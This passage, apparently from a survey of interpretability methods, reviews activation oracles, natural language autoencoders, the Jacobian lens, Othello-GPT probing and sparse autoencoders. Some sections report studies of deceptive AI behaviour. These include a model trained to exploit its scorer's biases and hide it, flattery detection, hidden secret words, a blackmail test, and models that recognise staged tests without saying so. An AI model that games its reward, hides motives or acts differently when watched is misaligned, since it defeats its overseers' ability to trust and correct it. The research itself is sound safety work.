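### Invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They wrote biographies of these people and interviews with them, trained only the target on these texts, and then asked the verbalizer about the people.

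In the first version of the dataset, the facts about people fitted stereotypes associated with their names. The tuned verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, and the text-only model did so 36% of the time without having seen any of the biographies. In the second version, Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, and the tuned verbalizer's score for countries fell to 3%. When it received states from a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts more closely than the ones the target had learned. In the third version, called "Fantasy", the people and their attributes were made up, and both verbalizers scored 0.00 on all six attributes.

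A score of zero has several possible explanations. The verbalizer may be unable to read facts that it has not itself learned, or to produce the name of an invented food that was not in its training data. The states may also have contained nothing about food. A network can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when a question requires it, so processing the person's name alone may not retrieve it.

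Mutual information doesn't help to decide between these, because a state that determines the name has the same mutual information with the food before and after training on the biographies. Evaluating a probe on people it was not trained on is more useful, because it tests whether states for different people with the same favourite food share something that a simple decoder can learn to read.

Li and colleagues ran such a probe on a larger Fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They also trained a verbalizer on the Fantasy texts so that it learned the facts too. On held-out people, the logistic probe scored between 0.18 and 0.38, the tuned verbalizer between 0.15 and 0.33, and Patchscopes between 0.18 and 0.47. With ten answers or fewer, always giving the most common one would score at least 0.10, so the probe's scores are weak evidence that the states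 held much about these attributes. The zeros on the smaller Fantasy dataset may therefore partly reflect information missing from the states, and they do not measure how badly a verbalizer reads information that is present.

The last experiment in the series is stronger evidence that the verbalizer reports its own knowledge. Li and colleagues gave the Fantasy-trained verbalizer states from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the Fantasy texts. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have failed. The tuned verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Averaged over the six attributes, the tuned verbalizer scored 0.24 when the target had been trained on the Fantasy texts and 0.27 when it had not. This rough comparison gives no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

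Some of these correct answers could be guesses, because the verbalizer had learned the short list of possible answers. The scores therefore don't show that it recalled facts about particular people. Guessing matters most for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts. Five independent guesses among ten equally common answers would include the right one 41% of the time. Whether recalled or guessed, the answers came from the verbalizer's training, because the target had never been trained on them.

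### What activation oracles recover

Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result. The original dataset was not public, so they reconstructed the shuffled version, in which the answers are real foods and sports, with 100 people. They trained the oracle to read states from the original model, then applied it to a copy trained on the biographies. Given only a prompt with a person's name, untrained open models used as verbalizers were right about 5% of the time, and fully trained oracles about 14%. Accuracy reached 35% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, although it did not clearly depend on which tasks the oracle had trained on. In Li and colleagues' study, the tuned verbalizer averaged about 4% on the shuffled version, but the two studies used different models and datasets.

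Part of the rise from 5% to 14% might come from training the oracle to give short, plausible answers. One could check by giving states from the target before it learned the biographies to the same oracle. The targets themselves answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the states may not hold the facts robustly, and they do not know what the best possible score would be.

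Their tests with secrets give better evidence that an oracle can report something that is not in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of a model to play a word game in which each copy hints at its own secret word but never says it. The oracle had not previously seen states from any of these copies. It named the secret word correctly 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. It could not have worked out from general knowledge which of the 20 words a particular copy was hiding. On another test, in which a model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

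Results on practical tasks have been less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and confidently made up details when asked to be specific. It attributed many apparent successes to text inversion, which the oracles' training encourages because much of that training consists of predicting nearby tokens.

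*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the failures to how people score the answers. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%. Yet the strength of its preference for "No" over "Yes" separated flattering from non-flattering cases with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The oracle's output therefore carried the information, but the fixed threshold for answering "Yes" hid it.

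They also changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, one that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's states on that text. This change alone raised the score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435. They say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

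### Checking a description by reconstructing the state

An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by training a second model to check the first. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer $V$ turns a state $h$ into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into a state. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

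$$\mathcal{L}(V,R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(V(h))\|^2\big].$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from texts to states. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor get closer to the original state.

Minimising the reconstruction error does not require the verbalizer to write readable English. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries in which Claude listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance of the states after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning in three Claude models.

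The verbalizer cannot copy out the whole input, because it writes fewer than 500 tokens and the training inputs were longer, though it sometimes quotes sentences from them.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

A small error means that the text contains enough for this reconstructor to find roughly the right state. The text need not be true. Imagine a verbalizer that reads network A's two units and reports both coins in plain English, but always states the opposite of $Y$. A reconstructor trained with it would learn to reverse the claim and recover both units exactly. The error would be zero and every statement about $Y$ would be false. More generally, for any reversible rewriting $\pi$ of the texts,

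$$\mathcal{L}(\pi\circ V,\; R\circ\pi^{-1}) = \mathcal{L}(V,R),$$

so the error cannot favour an honest description over a coded one. Only the initial summaries and the penalty for drifting do that.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) put the objection similarly in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify a state, and that a text can identify a state while describing it wrongly.

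Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by altering the texts before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order. However, the false report about $Y$ would pass the same test, because a faithful French translation would preserve the false claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a different check, replacing the reconstructor with one that was not trained alongside the verbalizer. A reconstructor that had learned from accurate descriptions would recover the state that the report about $Y$ describes, which is the wrong one.

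Systematic reversal is unlikely when training starts from sensible summaries. Isolated false details are a more realistic concern because they may barely affect the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions could be used to identify which state they belonged to, but worked poorly for telling a true account of that state from a nearly identical false one. When the false account differed by one mechanically changed word, scores were between 0.480 and 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. For fluent alternatives that a judge had confirmed to contain one false claim, the score was 0.602. Changing one token of a description rotated the reconstructed state by only 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true state.

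The descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty, which the passage did not name. A verbalizer could add such a detail from its own knowledge if the state encoded only "Korean court records". The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

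On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for a reader to use in deciding which claims to believe. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions for repeated themes. All these checks concern what was in the input, which anyone can look up. The same method doesn't work for claims about what the network was planning.

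### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An intervention can test such a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

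$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text}).$$

They then added a scaled $\Delta$ to the model's state at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked roughly half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent. Replacing the state with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

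The result shows that the reconstructor can turn a description into a change that the network responds to. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because a push towards "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem and describe a second experiment that avoids it. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push, even though the edit did not mention any number it might output. However, the behaviour itself varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version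 of the model.

### Does the model treat a test as a test?

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave differently than in real use. Some models say they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not express. They picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as "aware" if a grader found at least one description that referred to a test.

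This measure counted over 5% of responses as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those evaluations the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the rate as 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

A verbalizer might recognise a programming benchmark by itself, because it is a copy of a model trained on text about such benchmarks. Some of its descriptions mentioned them by name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it could in principle draw inferences beyond what the state encodes, but think it has less opportunity to do so because it sees one state at a time rather than the whole text. They also rewrote the prompts to sound more realistic, which they expected to lower the rate. The rate fell or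 stayed the same on all eleven evaluations they tried, although several differences were within the noise. This fits their interpretation, but the rate would also fall if the verbalizer were guessing from traces of the text, because a realistic prompt contains fewer signs of a test.

The other manipulation left the prompts unchanged. The researchers took the difference between the model's states when its prompt said it was being tested and its states when a matched prompt did not. Adding this difference to the states raised the rate of awareness on six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows that the descriptions respond to something in the states besides the wording of the prompt, but it does not show how much of it was present on an ordinary run.

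The percentages depend on the choice of 50 tokens and on counting a response if even one description qualifies, so they do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the autoencoder found suspicion less often than the model openly voiced it, and missed it even at tokens next to those where the model voiced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

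Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model most sharply raises the question of whose knowledge a verbalizer reports. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the known biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Without access to the model's training data, an automated investigator that could read the autoencoder's descriptions found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% using other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the relevant facts in its own weights. Whether the secret came from the state or from a copy of the model that produced it may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the state carried. A verbalizer for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system's biases as a general phenomenon, which suggests that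 the state did matter.

### A decoder made from the network's own output

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to read states in words without a second language model. A small change to a state at layer $\ell$ passes through the later layers and changes the network's final states, from which it chooses its words. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the final state changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

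$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The decoder, called the *Jacobian lens*, multiplies a state by $J_\ell$ and then applies the network's own last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words that the state makes the network more likely, on average across contexts, to output now or later. The lens contains no information about currencies or dynasties beyond what is in the network's weights, because it is a linear approximation to the network's later layers.

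The lens associates each token with one direction in the space of states. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together can describe almost any state. The researchers therefore count as verbalizable only what a few directions can capture. They define the *J-space* as all sums of a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the states.

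When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers tested whether the network uses this by exchanging two directions. With $V$ now standing for the matrix whose columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^{\dagger}$ for its pseudoinverse, they measured how much of each the state contained and swapped the amounts:

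$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. Everything outside these two directions stayed the same. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might have worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answers. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the network seems to use "spider" before it computes "8".

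They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. They found a concept's direction by a different method, averaging states from prompts about the concept, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped one part at a time in two experiments. In one, the model had to name an item it had thought of, such as a sport. In the other, it had to answer questions with an unstated middle step.

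| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five words | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first experiment and about 10% to 15% in the second. The rest also seemed to have most of its effect through the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

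The method partly guarantees the success in the first experiment, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the network's output. The questions with a hidden middle step are a stronger test, because the network has to use "spider" to work out a number that the swap did not supply.

Other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* show that a network also uses information that the lens does not reveal. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but the lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer. In a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish",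 but exchanging it for "French" changed only the answers to questions about the language, and the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

A word's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the state lacks the information or that the network does not use it. The lens may also miss information because it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and the researchers cannot rule out that those layers hold verbalizable information in a form the lens does not detect. The size of the J-space also depends on how many directions they allow, which they call somewhat arbitrary and vary between experiments.

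The J-space results also matter for judging a natural language autoencoder, because its description could in principle reconstruct most of a state and still leave out the small part that determines the network's answer. The autoencoder's reconstructions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which is more than the J-space accounts for in Sonnet 4.5. These figures are only roughly comparable, since the models and the methods of measurement differ.

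## How the choice of feature and of mapping changes the verdict

The Jacobian lens can find only concepts that have their own word, and a probe can find only the feature that its labels describe. In both cases, someone decides what to look for before the experiment starts. Two groups of researchers made this decision differently and so reached different conclusions about the same small network, which predicts moves in a board game.

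### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next square in each game from only a list of the squares played so far, without being given the rules or any description of a board.

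The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, and that copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal state after each move. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, were wrong on 1.7% at the network's best layer. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong on at least 25.4% of squares, which suggests that the probes were not computing the board state themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an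 essential way".

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes predicted these labels almost perfectly.

| Labels | Probe | Study | Lowest error at any layer |
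|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Li and colleagues | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | Li and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Nanda and colleagues | 0.4% |

### Why the labels matter

The current player is black at odd-numbered moves and white at even-numbered ones. Let $C$ be 1 for a black disc, $M$ be 1 for a disc that is "mine", and $T$ be 0 at odd moves and 1 at even moves. Then

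$$C = M \text{ XOR } T.$$

This is network A again, where $Y$ is the colour, $K$ is the turn and $Y$ XOR $K$ is ownership. If a state holds ownership and the turn separately, and all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe with a logistic output extracts 0 bits about colour. The probe can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, because a square is occupied once its name has appeared in the list of moves.

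The error rates fit this explanation. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so on average about 53% of squares are occupied over a whole game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong on about 27% of squares. Linear probes for colour did only slightly better than that on the trained network, and Li and colleagues reported an error of 26.7% on the first layer of the untrained network.

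The choice of inputs also matters, as in network A. At odd moves "mine" means black, so an interpreter who collected only odd moves would have reported that the network represents colour linearly.

Mutual information again gives no reason to prefer either description, but the rules of the game favour ownership. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour the mover has, so a network that recorded ownership could apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves and others that attended only to the opponent's.

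### Changing the board inside the network

Both groups checked whether the network uses what their probes read. Li and colleagues changed the state $x$ by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the real board. If $B'$ allowed $N$ legal moves, they compared the network's top $N$ predictions with those moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they did not change the state. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and therefore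 counts as two errors, so the network made mistakes in at most 6% of cases. On boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change.

Nanda and colleagues only had to add a probe's direction to the network's internal state. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the direction for "mine" at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 without the change. Making an occupied square empty left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

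These results show that the network uses its record of the board, but successfully changing one square doesn't by itself favour either set of labels. In any one position, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning it from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, depending on whose turn it is. The better evidence for ownership is that one direction can be used to make these changes on both players' turns. A single direction for "black" could not be used this way, because the direction that works stands for black on one player's turns and for white on the other's.

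Besides ownership, another candidate feature is whether the latest move flipped a disc. A linear probe could identify the flipped discs, and subtracting the direction for "flipped" reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. Nobody had expected the network to keep track of flips, because a transformer with eight layers cannot update the board one move at a time over a game of 60 moves. An interpreter who probed only for the board would not have found the "flipped" feature.

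Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the force of gravity between two objects, with one neuron that holds the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and Newton's law uses the square. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". But if the next layer divides by the neuron's value without first taking a square root, the network computes with squared distance, which is some reason to think that the natural feature doesn't depend only on the observer.

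### One board or many local rules

Even if the network records who owns each square, it might use a single complete board to choose its moves, or it might apply many separate rules that each depend on a few squares. The interventions don't distinguish these possibilities well, because they alter one square at a time and the legality of a move depends on only a few squares. A network that applied local rules to those squares would also respond correctly.

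For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which linear probes had all 64 squares right, and the first layer at which the network's last step, applied early, listed exactly the legal moves. A network that works out the board and then the moves should get the board right first. But from about move 30 onwards, Othello-GPT often had the moves right first, and this became more common as the game went on. The result was similar when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

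One possible explanation is that simpler rules suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But the network still used the board at that stage, since altering a square after move 30 still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that several mechanisms contribute to the same prediction, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

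This evidence also depends on the decoders. The network may be able to use information about the board at a layer where a linear probe still makes mistakes, in which case the board only appears to come second. The probes' accuracy also fell late in the game, and Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network was failing to compute the whole board or no longer needed it.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests that fragmentation of this kind is normal. On this hypothesis, a network's competence is often split among parts that each work reliably in a limited range of cases, and its representations often fail to match the natural variables of the subject. Othello-GPT is a reason for caution about the second claim, because colour looked like the natural variable and the network's representation seemed awkward until researchers tried a different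 variable.

### Whether unsupervised methods remove the choice

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. If its features came from the network alone, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160m. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary features, on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each dictionary feature in one with a different partner in the other so as to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did this pairing twice, once using the directions that the autoencoders read from the state and once using the directions they used to rebuild it. They counted a dictionary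 feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Two autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their dictionary features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in a second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

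Agreement depends on how the interpreter sets up the autoencoder and on the threshold the interpreter chooses, here 0.7. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their entries than for those that allow a fixed number of entries at a time. Earlier studies of the penalised kind, which used smaller dictionaries, had found over 90% of entries in common.

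The size of a dictionary also affects what it contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether autoencoders find a list of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They took features from a larger autoencoder's dictionary and added them one at a time to a smaller autoencoder trained on the same states. In GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, some additions helped the smaller autoencoder reproduce the states more accurately, which showed that its dictionary had been incomplete. Others made it less accurate because they duplicated what it already had.

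The larger dictionaries had a different fault. Many of their entries could be split into simpler parts, as Leask and colleagues found by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It split an entry for Einstein, for example, into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

The training objective encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions at right angles, each of length 1, and its state for a blue square is the sum $b+s$. A dictionary with one entry per colour and shape copies the state exactly with two entries of strength 1. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the nine combinations. Its entry for "blue square" is $(b+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which copies the state exactly with a single strength of $\sqrt{2}$. The usual penalty on total strength is then

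$$\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \quad\text{for six entries}, \qquad \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda \quad\text{for nine}.$$

Given enough room, training therefore prefers the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

Even one fixed dictionary can describe the same state in two ways. Suppose it contains two entries at right angles, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and a third, $f_3 = (f_2-f_1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

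$$f_1 + f_2 = 2f_1 + \sqrt{2}\,f_3.$$

Both sides reproduce the state exactly with two entries, so a rule that only limits the number of entries gives no reason to choose between them. Yet an interpreter who has named the entries will get a different account of what the state contains from each side. Penalising total strength or counting the bits needed to record the strengths would break the tie, but the interpreter then has to justify that rule.

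### Structure in the states and structure in the computation

Some critics think better dictionaries would not solve the problem. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from the states at one layer, without information about how later layers use them. Suppose two networks produce identical states for coloured shapes, but the later layers of one treat colour and shape separately, while those of the other respond only to particular combinations. The same training run would give both networks the same dictionary, so that dictionary must misdescribe at least one of them. On this argument, autoencoders find features of the activations, which may not be the features the model computes with.

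The states also contain patterns that come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve because of how they were collected, but treats them as unrelated. A dictionary may still describe the curve in detail. Or suppose ten units together approximate the square of an input, and the next layer uses only a single weighted sum of them. The nine directions at right angles to that sum do not affect the output, but training an autoencoder on the ten units does not favor the one direction that does.

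One reply is to give the autoencoder the missing information. Researchers can train it to preserve the network's output as well as its state, jointly train dictionaries for several layers while penalizing the connections between them, or break down the network's weights instead of its states. Critics agree that these approaches are promising, but doubt that existing versions handle all the examples the critics have raised.

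Researchers can also test a dictionary after training it, by intervening on a feature and checking whether the later layers respond. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, flipped a model's answers by deleting 16 dictionary features. Such tests can reveal that a feature is unused. They are less good at revealing that the dictionary's features differ from the ones the network uses, because deleting a "blue square" feature would change the output even if the network uses blue and square separately.

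Leask and colleagues give a more modest defence. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise see a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the space of states, rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses. Accepting this view means giving up on a complete list of what is in a network, which some researchers had wanted so they could check, for example, that a model will never lie.

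Dictionaries can disagree even when a network has definite features. If a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle, two dictionaries may divide the circle at different places, and both will approximate the same structure. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their autoencoders to the training objective, which has many local optima. They also found that features shared by more autoencoders tended to have more accurate descriptions. An interpreter could therefore restrict her claims to features that recur across random seeds, though the preference for "blue square" could affect every seed.

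### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Causal tests face a similar problem, because the researcher has to choose which part of a state an interchange intervention should swap. If a variable of the proposed algorithm is spread over many units, she needs an alignment map $\varphi$ that rewrites the state as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. She applies $\varphi$ to the source and base states, copies those numbers from the source to the base, and applies the inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ to get a state that the network can continue from. She usually finds $\varphi$ by training it until the network's output after the swap agrees with the algorithm's.

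A powerful enough map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it does not follow. Imagine network C, with one unit that holds $Y$ and another that holds $K$. It outputs 1 if the first unit is above a threshold, so it simply passes $Y$ along. The proposed algorithm is more roundabout: it computes $W = Y \text{ XOR } K$, stores it, and later combines it with $K$ to recover $Y$. Take the map

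$$\varphi(Y, K) = (Y \text{ XOR } K,\; K),$$

and swap its first number. The new list is $(W_s, K_b)$, where $s$ marks the source and $b$ the base. Translating back gives the state $(W_s \text{ XOR } K_b,\; K_b)$, and the network outputs $W_s$ XOR $K_b$. The algorithm makes exactly this prediction for every pair of inputs. Yet network C never computes an XOR. The map and its inverse do that.

No linear map can pass the same test. Let the base be $(0,0)$, for which the output is 0. Under a linear map, each swap shifts the first unit, and the shift from the source $(1,1)$ is the sum of the shifts from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The algorithm requires the output to be 1 for $(1,0)$ and for $(0,1)$, so each of those shifts must take the unit above its threshold. Their sum would also take it above the threshold, but the algorithm requires the output to be 0 for $(1,1)$.

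*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, contains a proof that this problem is general. If there is no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Every layer is injective, so that its state determines the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
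- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The test here allows only swaps of values that actual inputs can produce. The main idea is the same as in network C. Because a state determines the input, the map can compute the value of any variable in any algorithm and store it separately. A swap then usually creates a combination that no real input produces. Countably many inputs leave most of the space of states unused, so there is room for these combinations. The inverse map can send each such combination to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

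### What happens in trained and untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training on examples can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map: maps that pick out single units, linear maps that rotate or reflect the state, and nonlinear maps built from invertible neural networks. They measured how often the network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's.

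In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two were equal to each other if and only if the last two were. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. With linear maps, the algorithm agreed well with the network in the first layers and much less in the third, which suggested that the network stores the two equalities early on. With nonlinear maps, agreement was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the equalities were stored. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% agreement.

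The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm on untrained models of every size. These models have random weights and cannot complete the sentences, so they fail the fifth condition of the theorem. The agreement must therefore come from what the map has learned about steering the model's output.

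All three kinds of map failed for an algorithm that copies the first list of numbers and computes the answer from it. Agreement stayed at about 50%, probably because the nonlinear maps were still too small. Agreement was also low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues regard this as a sign that such tests should give more weight to generalisation. A map that also works for new names is harder to explain as memorisation.

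### Restricting the map to linear functions

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. The example of network C shows that this gives the test some content, because a linear map cannot compute an XOR itself. There is also some reason to expect networks to store information linearly. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which Nanda and colleagues suggest makes it easy for different units to extract different features from the same state. The experiments with names also give the restriction some support. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training. Agreement under linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas agreement under the largest nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start.

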